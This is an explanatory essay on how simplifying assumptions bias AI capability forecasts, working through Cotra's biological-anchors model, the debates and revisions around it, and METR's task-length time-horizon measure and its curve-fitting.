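# Simplifying assumptions in models that forecast AI capability and risk, and the bias they can hide

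## How forecasting models simplify, and when simplification becomes bias

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, how fast they will improve, or how likely they are to cause serious harm. Governments, AI companies and research funders use them to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Some forecasters survey experts or read the odds in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Others extend past trends, or build models that estimate future ability from the computing power developers can buy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts from surveys, markets and computing-power models had all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. It also found that the field lacks forecasts that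 have come due, so nobody can yet judge these methods by their record.

All of these forecasts simplify, because nobody can write down everything that bears on the future of AI, and a model that included it all would be too large to run or understand. Many simplifications are harmless, but some bias the forecast by pushing it systematically in one direction, even if the modeller didn't intend it. For example, assuming that money never runs out tends to make forecast dates too early, while assuming that programmers will find no further ways to save computing power tends to make them too late.

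### The parts of a forecasting model

A forecasting model uses explicit assumptions and a calculation to turn present data or judgements into a statement about the future. Suppose someone wants to forecast when a developer will first train an AI system with a thousand times the computing power of today's largest training run. That event is the target. The data are the sizes and dates of past training runs. The structure is the form of the calculation, here a curve on which computing power doubles at a steady pace. The doubling time is a parameter, a number the model needs as input, and in this example it is six months. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the output is five years from now.

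A reader who doubts the six-month figure can substitute nine months and get seven and a half years. Challenging the curve takes more work, because the reader has to propose another one and rebuild the calculation. So structural assumptions (choices about the form of the model rather than the numbers in it) tend to get less scrutiny than parameters, even when more depends on them.

The first simplification is the choice of what to forecast. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is odd, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that outperform people at every task ought to be able to do every job. The researchers probably had no worked-out theory of what would happen in between. Some of the gap must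 come from wording, since Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of a single definition can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

Even the apparent speed at which experts are changing their minds depends on the target. Compared with the survey a year earlier, the median forecast for machines that can do every task had moved 13 years closer, while the one for full automation of labour had moved 48 years closer. Both targets are valid, but a forecast for one is misleading when used for the other. Citing 2047 as the year when human work ends makes that outcome look nearer than the respondents forecast, and very capable machines look remote if 2116 is given as the year to start worrying about them. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as systems that can do *most* economically valuable work at or above human level, which is a lower bar than every task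 and could produce yet another date.

### Leaving things out and putting false things in

Models can simplify in two ways. Abstraction leaves out a feature of the real system without saying anything false about it. For example, a model might relate computing power to ability but leave out who pays for the computing power. It can still support a conditional statement, such as "with this much computing power, a system could do that", which can be true whoever pays. Idealisation adds an assumption that the modeller knows or suspects is false, such as that spending can grow without limit.

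The philosopher Onora O'Neill drew this distinction in ethics, in *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987). Critics had long complained that moral theories were too abstract. O'Neill replied that all reasoning abstracts, and that the real problem was idealisation. A theorist who describes people as perfectly rational and independent is describing a different sort of person, not just leaving out people's confusions and dependants. The theorist can then come to treat this imagined person as the standard and everyone else as defective.

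Charles Mills took the argument into political philosophy. In *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology* (2005), he objected to theories of justice that start from equal individuals with unrealistic capacities and barely address actual oppression. He wrote that such theorising relies on idealisation "to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". Theorists then treat the favoured case as normal and the injustices they should be explaining as departures from it, which they leave for others to address later. Brännmark points out in *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* (2025) that this effect has little to do with what the theorists intend.

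Mills wrote about injustice, and only the mechanism he described carries over to forecasting. Researchers tend to test AI systems on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, because those are easy to score. If a forecaster then treats those tasks as typical of work in general, messy work becomes an exception, and progress will look faster than it is. Conversely, a forecaster who takes today's office, with its meetings and approval chains, as the normal setting for AI will treat a firm that reorganises itself around the technology as an oddity, and will expect change to come slowly.

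O'Neill and Mills both preferred abstraction to idealisation, reasoning that subtracting from the truth leaves something true. Brännmark doubts that the distinction can justify this preference. One objection, from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, is that an idealised model is still a complete picture of how some factors fit together, so one can ask how closely it matches reality. An abstract model is incomplete and may not give even an approximate picture of the dynamics. Brännmark adds that omission alone can distort. A model of human choice that leaves out biases and rules of thumb depicts an overly rational person, even though nobody has asserted anything false.

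The calculation about the thousandfold training run, which leaves out money, shows how this happens in a forecast. The omission is harmless as long as the question is conditional, but once the model gives a date, it has the same effect as assuming that money never limits growth. The same omission is therefore an abstraction in the conditional question and works as an idealisation in the dated forecast. An explicit idealisation is, if anything, easier to deal with, because a critic can compare "no limit" with real budgets but may miss an omission altogether.

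### Reasons for idealising

In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) defined idealisation as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories" and sorted it by the modeller's reasons for introducing it.

In Galilean idealisation, a modeller deliberately distorts a problem that is currently too hard to solve in full, and expects to remove the distortion as data and methods improve. For example, a forecaster might assume a constant growth rate because there are too few data points to fit a changing one.

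Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make the difference to the outcome and drops the rest permanently. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of counters sit on a checkerboard, and each counter moves if too few of its neighbours are the same kind. Schelling left out rents and landlords and had no plan to add them, because he wanted to show that mild preferences alone can produce sharp segregation. A forecaster who lets computing power stand for everything that drives AI progress similarly assumes that the omitted details don't make the difference to the outcome.

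In multiple-models idealisation, scientists build several models that contradict one another, each with its own distortions, because no single model serves all their aims. Weather services do this. In AI forecasting, one model might be used to estimate a date and another to show how AI could speed up its own development.

In *Idealization*, Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue that each kind of idealization has its own justification. It follows that each goes wrong in its own way. A Galilean distortion is meant to be temporary and becomes a problem when nobody removes it. A minimalist model may omit a factor that matters. Multiple models may share a false assumption, which makes their agreement look like independent confirmation when it is not.

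Walmsley argues in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization* that the scheme's minimalist kind is too minimal and that its multiple-models kind misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which scientists run a collection of models and study the results together. This matters when a forecaster averages several models of AI progress, because averaging treats them as rival estimates of one quantity, and models built for different purposes may not estimate the same thing. Weisberg's definition also covers only deliberate distortion, so it leaves out the false assumptions that modellers never noticed making, which include some of the most consequential in forecasts.

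### Whether an idealisation must be removable

The classic justification for relying on a false idealisation comes from the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who held in 1985 that idealisations are acceptable as long as scientists can, at least in principle, replace them later. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes this replacement as a way of showing that the idealisations are harmless. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) goes through McMullin's main example. In 1913 Niels Bohr modelled the hydrogen atom as an electron orbiting a nucleus at rest, and calculated the motion with Newton's mechanics, although electrons in low orbits move fast enough for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity. His model refined Bohr's energy levels, predicted fine detail that physicists had observed in the hydrogen spectrum, and reproduced Bohr's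 results for slow electrons, so those results had not depended on the false assumption. The philosopher John Earman turned the idea into a rule that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealisations are removed.

Several philosophers have objected that this is too demanding. On Weisberg's reading, it requires scientists to work back to a full representation of the system. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan reply that scientists never had a full representation. They argue that scientists start from simple models and build up, so there is no series of simplifications to undo. Angela Potochnik goes further, arguing that some idealisations are permanent and that scientists put little effort into removing them or even controlling their influence.

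Luo and Chua concede that nobody ever has the full representation, but they argue that a model can still be checked against a less idealised one, even if that one contains idealisations of its own. The check may hold only within a limited range. They find that physicists do this by relaxing an assumption inside a model, comparing the model with other models, or taking measurements.

This seems the right standard for forecasts, but forecasters can meet only part of it. They can relax an assumption today, for example by putting a ceiling on spending, and they can compare their model with a differently built one. They cannot yet measure the AI of 2040, whereas physicists had already measured the Rydberg constant, a number that governs the hydrogen spectrum, when Bohr's model produced a figure close to it. Sommerfeld also had a well-tested theory, relativity, to put in place of the false assumption.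 A forecaster who replaces the false assumption "spending grows without limit" with "spending levels off in 2031" is often guessing.

### What happens when modellers add detail

Three terms from the study of models help explain what adding detail to a simplified model achieves. Ground truth is the observed outcome used to check a forecast or measurement. Validation tests whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use, most directly by comparing its output with ground truth. Sensitivity analysis changes the assumptions, one by one or together, to see how much the result moves. It needs no ground truth, so a forecaster can do it right away, but it shows only what the result depends on. A model can still be wrong even if its result barely moves.

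Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, studied how extra detail affects models that have no data for validation. They gave each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, ran the models many times with values drawn from those distributions, and measured the spread of the results. Then they calculated how much of the spread came from each parameter alone, from pairs acting together, from triplets, and so on. They used this to compute a model's "effective dimensions", of which there are two kinds. The first is the number of parameters that are each responsible for more than 5% of the spread, counting their interactions with others. The second is the highest order of interaction needed to account for 99% of the spread.

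Adding detail to a model can widen the spread of its forecast. Suppose a forecast multiplies several independent factors, each uncertain by 30% (its standard deviation is 30% of its mean). With *k* factors, the relative uncertainty of the output is √((1 + 0.3²)ᵏ − 1), which is 30% for one factor, 54% for three and 117% for ten. With ten factors, about a third of the variance comes from interactions, where several factors are high or low at once. A simpler model that fixes nine of the ten at their average values gives the same central estimate, but looks almost four times as precise only because it treats nine uncertain factors as certain.

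Puy and colleagues found the same tendency in more than two million artificial models, randomly generated from thirteen mathematical forms, and in working models from several fields. One working model follows radioactive material as it leaks from a waste store, through a buffer and the surrounding rock, to the people who drink the water. From stage to stage, the number of parameters that mattered rose from one to two, then five, then six, and the uncertainty grew each time, most of all where the material passed from the buffer into the rock. Puy and colleagues concluded that regulators should limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer, since the eventual dose to humans is too hard to predict. Among three models of the spread of COVID-19, the most detailed gave the most uncertain estimates. The middle one's estimates had almost the same spread as the simplest one's, however, so added detail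 does not always add much uncertainty.

Their irrigation example, by contrast, counts against the simple model. To estimate how much water a crop needs, modellers first choose a formula for evaporation from a reference crop. About fifty are in use, and the results from two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. When Puy and colleagues chose between these two at random for each run, the output became far more uncertain than with either alone. A modeller who used only one formula would have reported a narrow range because it left out the uncertainty about which formula to use.

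Puy and colleagues measured spread, not error, which they could not have measured without ground truth. The University of Birmingham press release *Number-crunching maths models may give policy makers major headache* therefore overstates the result when it describes complicated models as possibly "delivering 'wrong' answers". A detailed model may give a wider range that is also less biased, which for many purposes is a good trade. Puy and colleagues say that they do not consider simple models inherently better, and that detail can reveal unexpected behaviour. The result also does not apply when the added part of a model comes with good data of its own. It does undermine the expectation that a forecast must become more precise as its model becomes more detailed. Detail can also make a model harder to test, because a model that takes days to run once cannot be run the thousands of times that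 a proper sensitivity analysis needs. Puy and colleagues suspect that some detailed models pass for accurate because their design makes it so hard to show otherwise.

### Four tests for a simplification

So neither falsehood nor lack of detail is enough to condemn an assumption. Four questions do better.

A reader cannot correct for an assumption that the modeller doesn't declare. Puy and colleagues ask how many people outside the field know that climate models meet the target of 1.5 degrees of warming by relying on "negative emissions", a technology that engineers have yet to develop fully. But declaring an assumption doesn't justify it. Chung (2023), in a review of the statistician Erica Thompson's book *Escape from Model Land*, discusses DICE, an economic model of climate change whose estimate of the cost of four degrees of warming was, as recently as 2018, only about 4% of world output.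 DICE's results depend heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much the future counts relative to the present. Its creator, William Nordhaus, says so openly, but choosing the rate is still a moral judgement.

If readers know which direction a simplifying assumption biases a forecast, they can adjust the estimate or treat it as a limit, such as an earliest date or a highest value. If they don't, the assumption adds uncertainty in both directions. The direction is harder to establish for a whole model than for one assumption, because some assumptions may make the forecast too early and others too late, and the net effect depends on the size of each error as well as its direction.

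One test of a simplifying assumption is whether the conclusion survives when someone relaxes it, which is a weaker form of Earman's rule. Modelers usually relax assumptions one at a time. This is a good start, but it misses interactions, since two changes that have little effect separately may overturn the result together. The conclusion matters more in this test than the exact number, because a forecast date can move by four years without changing a decision.

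A simplifying assumption should suit the model's stated use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) makes this test part of a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. It borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that help understanding, and decision-makers would have to show that each is "true enough for the decision in hand". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the procedure on an invented robotics company and on a book-length argument that advanced AI would kill everyone, and found such falsehoods at every level of uncertainty. These were trials on paper, and nobody has yet shown that the procedure improves real decisions. But the standard is sound, because an assumption can be good enough for one use and not for another,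 so modellers and readers have to check it again whenever the model is put to a new use.

A false assumption can pass all four. In the earlier example, the thousandfold training run is five years away. An agency might want to know whether it can safely wait three years before writing rules for systems of that size. The modeller states that money is unlimited, which is false, but the error clearly makes the estimate too early, since any real budget would delay the run. A spending limit therefore wouldn't change the conclusion, and the agency is safer with an estimate that is too early than one that is too late. Rejecting the forecast because one of its assumptions is false would be a mistake, since every forecast makes false assumptions. Chung reports that Thompson considers trusting models too little as much of a problem as trusting them too much. The five-year figure would be much less useful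 for deciding when to open a power station to supply the training run, because opening it too early would be expensive.

The same calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays at six months. This is plausible and fits the past, so few readers would question it. But if each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, the thousandfold run arrives in 2.7 years, before the agency's three years are up. If each takes 15% more time, the run is about ten years off. Nobody knows beforehand which way the doubling time would drift, and early data would do little to settle it, because the first three doublings would land within three months of the steady schedule in either case. The assumption therefore fails on both direction and relaxation. Critics who focused on the false assumption about money would have missed this one, which could ruin the agency's plan.

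## Biological anchors: computing power as a stand-in for capability

The calculation in the previous section gave a date for the thousandfold training run but didn't show what the resulting system could do. A forecaster who uses trends in computing power to predict when AI will gain an ability also has to estimate how much computing power that ability takes. The landmark attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. As Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022), the foundation asked her when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated around 2050, which most forecasters now think is too late.

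### How Cotra arrived at a date

Cotra forecast when developers could train a "transformative" model, one that, once many copies of it were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

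Nobody had trained a transformative model, so there was no direct data on the first question. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making one. A 2022 guide from the research group Epoch AI explains the six answers she considered, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, assuming that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

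The other four anchors assume that a transformative model would do about as much computation per second of experience as a brain does, and then estimate how much experience it would need in training. For the genome anchor, Cotra gave the model as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. For the three neural network anchors, she gave it as many as artificial networks that do that much computation usually have.

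Cotra's short, medium and long horizons differ in how much experience the model needs to tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word of a text takes about a second, while learning to run a long project might take months per attempt. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from there to 12 days, and the long from 12 days to 32 years. The computation needed for training is roughly the computation per second, times the seconds per example, times the number of examples, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires about a thousand times as much computation.

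| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
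| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. The figures come from her report and spreadsheet. Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, and some of its medians differ from hers by up to a factor of ten. The anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, and even the lowest is 100,000 times the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020.

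For the second question, Cotra extended three trends. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less computation, would shrink the requirement at the rates in the table. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was the probability that the requirement had fallen below what a developer could afford. This probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

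### Three idealisations

The first idealisation is that computing power alone is enough to produce a capability. Cotra estimated when the necessary computation would become affordable, and left out whether developers would also have the data, the testing and the legal permission. Leaving these out is an abstraction, but it becomes an idealisation when someone reads the result as a date for transformative AI. She expected the model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI around 2025, because other obstacles would probably remain, and to underestimate it around 2075, because researchers would probably have found a different route by then.

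Cotra also assumed that the brain is a relevant comparison, and it is unclear in which direction any resulting error would run. Engineers usually build things less efficiently than nature does, which was one of her reasons for raising the lifetime anchor tenfold from the raw estimate of 10²⁷. But a computer chip can run a billion steps of arithmetic one after another in a second, which an evolved brain cannot.

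The third idealisation is that algorithmic progress is smooth and slow. Cotra said she had thought about this part of the model least and had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She added that some readers would want to shorten the halving time instead.

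### What a faster rate does to the date

Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), compares Cotra's inputs with later measurements by Epoch AI. Epoch found that algorithms for the most advanced models improved about threefold a year, which halves the computing power needed for the same performance every 7.6 months.

The medium-horizon anchor illustrates the effect on the forecast, with its requirement fixed at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, the gap is a factor of 3 × 10¹¹, or about 38 doublings. On Cotra's long-run assumptions, falling prices close 0.4 doublings a year and rising spending closes 0.5. Algorithms close another 0.5 if the requirement halves every two years. At the combined rate of 1.4 doublings a year, the gap closes in 27 years, in 2047. With the measured rate, algorithms contribute 1.58 doublings a year,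 and the gap closes in 2035, twelve years earlier. The unadjusted 16-month figure from the image networks would have given 2043, so Cotra's adjustment accounts for about four of the twelve years and her reliance on image networks for the other eight.

This calculation ignores the faster growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025. It also leaves out her limit on total algorithmic progress, which for this anchor is a thousandfold reduction. Treating that limit as a hard stop changes the picture:

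| Requirement halves every | With the thousandfold limit | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2051 | 2047 |
| 7.6 months | 2051 | 2035 |

With the limit in place, the faster rate doesn't change the date. Algorithmic progress reaches the thousandfold limit by 2026 instead of 2040, but lower prices and higher spending still have to close the rest of the gap, which takes until 2051 either way. Removing only the limit moves the date by four years, while changing both assumptions moves it by sixteen, so a modeller who tested them one at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much.

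Alexander blames the rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra assumed and doesn't discuss her limit on total progress. But if algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the total improvement is already about as large as Cotra allowed for this anchor by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thought correcting the inputs would be a waste of time. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as an imaginary dialogue, starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, extended the trend in supercomputers, and forecast strong AI for around 2010. The hardware arrived in 2008 without strong AI.

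Yudkowsky argues that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing power, but they know almost nothing about how much AI requires. He thinks the brain can't help them estimate this, because an AI will use computation in a completely different way. He points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, comparing computation seems better than comparing energy only because we know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

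He also objects to treating algorithmic progress as a steady reduction in the computing power that a fixed method needs. If requirements had halved every two to three years since 2006, researchers should be able to match the AI of 2021 using only the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power. Yudkowsky finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks with more than a few layers. He expects researchers to find a different method that needs less computing power, so assuming a shorter halving time would not address his objection to the model's structure.

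Computing power has been a better stand-in for ability than Yudkowsky expected, which weakens part of his case. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Alexander finds that progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing power, along fairly predictable curves, and that no new approach has overturned those curves.

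That doesn't show that the brain comparison is right, because ability could rise steadily with computing power and still reach the transformative level at an amount unrelated to brains. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go, but he acknowledges that this may be luck. He also points out that the forecast barely changes if the only anchor kept is a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. This shows only that the average is close to that anchor, which could be wrong.

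The date is, however, not very sensitive to errors in the requirement. At 1.4 doublings a year, a tenfold error moves it by a little over two years. But the full range of thirteen orders of magnitude spans 31 years, so someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that the anchors carry no information should conclude that the model gives no reason to favor 2035 over 2060.

### A bound, an estimate or a framework

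Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he defended it as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) argues that if training one enormous model would work but be very expensive, then by the time a developer can afford it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or by a cheaper route. Cotra's date is then a soft upper bound, meaning that the technology will probably have arrived by that date, and the possibility of a cheaper method is a reason to expect it sooner.

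Yudkowsky rejected this too, because it assumes that the compute-intensive method works at all. He admitted in the dialogue that this put him in an awkward position. If the method might not work, the date isn't reliably too late, so he couldn't use the same argument to claim that it was. He ended up arguing separately that Cotra's calculation was uninformative and that his own view of AI implied earlier dates.

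Karnofsky's argument supports treating 2050 as a soft upper bound, but not as a median. Cotra acknowledged that her estimates should be too late if the model was right about the expensive route, but she thought other distortions pushed the opposite way and settled on treating the result as a rough central estimate. Readers who planned around 2050 as the most likely time were therefore using it as she had suggested. Nothing since 2020 counts against 2050 as a soft upper bound.

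Others valued the model more for the way it organises disagreement than for the date it gives. A comment under Cotra's post compares it with climate models and argues that even people who think data is the bottleneck can use it if they raise the requirement and add their own trend for data. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* runs Cotra's model on forecasts that superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, made in a tournament on existential risk. This moves the median to about 2090. Most of the difference arises because the superforecasters expect the price of computation to fall more slowly and spending to grow more slowly, so the two sides can focus their debate on those two trends. With the superforecasters' most cautious inputs, the model gives transformative AI by 2100 a probability below 50%.

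In the other direction, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet soon after it came out and getting a median of around 2030. The same model can give 2030, 2050 or 2090 depending on who chooses the inputs. This makes it useful for finding where forecasters disagree, but it provides no evidence for any of those dates until somebody checks the inputs.

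### Which inputs were wrong

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The first three changes she listed all lowered her estimate of the computation required. For instance, she now thought that AI able to do most AI research would be transformative enough, and that it could learn to do so from short tasks. She also found that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed.

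Forecasters kept using her general approach after her numbers were out of date. In 2023 Tom Davidson built a larger model for Open Philanthropy around "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. One operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. He also modelled AI speeding up research, but kept the assumption that developers would reach human-level AI by improving and scaling current methods. Sarma and colleagues say that the central estimates from models centred on computing power now fall in the 2030s. They recommend that independent organisations test such models and compare their predictions with what happens, as climate scientists do with theirs.

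Alexander's retrospective partly does this. It draws on a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox, who replaced the old growth rates with Epoch AI's. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30% a year when the measured rate was 200%. They also made a smaller error by leaving out the growing length of training runs. Both errors made their forecasts too late. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

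Alexander attributes the error to the choice of benchmark. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. By 2020, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains available on it, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for improvement. Cotra had thought the benchmark was a reason to expect slower progress on transformative AI, but it turned out to suggest faster progress.

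Alexander reports that Davidson's model points to 2030 with the new inputs. Crox's new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because Crox judged that AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Alexander's conclusion that one bad estimate can ruin a forecast that gets almost everything else right is therefore a little too simple. Researchers can measure growth rates, but the requirement is still a judgement, and Cotra's own revision had also relied mainly on lowering it. Transformative AI has not arrived, so "twenty years too late" compares the 2020 forecast with newer forecasts, not with the actual date.

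Even so, the assumption of slow algorithmic progress caused the largest measurable error, making the forecast date too late. The smoothness assumption held up much better. The assumption of slow progress passed only the first of the four tests in the previous section, because Cotra declared it with unusual candour. She misjudged the direction of the error, and her date does not hold when the rate and the limit are relaxed together. The assumption was good enough for a soft upper bound but was a poor basis for the central estimate she offered.

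The model also obscured how much its forecast depended on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra spread the computing power required over thirteen orders of magnitude, but for each anchor used a single value for the time algorithmic progress would take to halve that requirement. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this made the model overconfident. He correctly expected faster algorithmic progress, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. The wide range of anchors made the model look cautious, yet it gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Anyone relying on it in 2020 would have had little reason to start preparing for AI in the early 2030s.

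Forecasts based on measured growth rates can also be wrong. If physical computing power keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at the rates Epoch AI measured, the medium-horizon calculation gives 2031. But Crox expects growth in computing power to slow by about 2030, when a single developer would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the next generation of data centres. On the same figures, effective compute passed the median of the lifetime anchor around 2025 without producing a second Industrial Revolution. A forecaster who relied on that anchor, which requires the least compute, would have predicted too early a date even with the correct growth rates.

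## METR's time horizon: task length as a measure of capability

Cotra's model required a guess about how much computing power a transformative system would need. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring what AI systems can already do and extending the trend. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length means how long the task takes a person. METR estimates that the horizon of leading systems has grown exponentially, from about a second in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. Forecasts such as AI 2027 extrapolate that growth.

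A two-hour time horizon means that an AI system succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The system usually finishes them several times faster than the person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against the common misreading that the system can work alone for two hours.

### From tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

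METR estimates how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and timing them. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it recruits these "baseliners" mainly through its staff's professional networks, asks for a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and sets them a qualifying task. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so two and eight hours average to four hours, not five. Nguyen and Fithian point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

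Each AI system attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for the probability *p* that the system succeeds on a task of length *t*:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The 50% horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each system, METR chooses the *h* and β that make the system's actual passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

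Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The tenfold ratio between them corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. On this curve, the model should succeed on 98% of attempts at one-minute tasks and 91% at 15-minute tasks.

A 50% success rate usually averages over tasks with different chances of success. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks roughly that long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

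Finally, METR plots the logarithm of *h* against the systems' release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, put the long-run figure at six to seven months in a January 2026 note for METR. Growth has since been faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives METR's November 2026 figure as about 3.6 months. At the older rate the horizon roughly triples in a year, and at the newer one it grows tenfold.

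### Why failures on easy tasks change the long end

METR had no theory of why success should follow a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, describes the curve as a convenient form and not as an explanation of how a model's reasoning fails. The paper also tried a curve on which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude.

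However, the choice matters considerably for the exact horizon of a leading system. METR published an analysis of this by the statistician Alexander Barry in March 2026. A logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a 12-hour horizon gives a 99.9% chance of success on a one-minute task, but real systems sometimes fail such easy tasks. When they do, the failure adds more than nine times as much to the fitting penalty as a failure on a task with even odds. The fitting procedure therefore produces a flatter curve, which gives easy tasks a lower chance of success.

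Flattening the curve moves the point where it crosses 50%. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks. A curve through that point with a slope of 1 gives a 50% horizon of 9.3 hours, while a slope of 0.6 gives 16.4 hours. The 80% horizon falls from 2.3 hours to 1.6. No tasks are longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on long tasks to correct the error.

Barry demonstrated the problem by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

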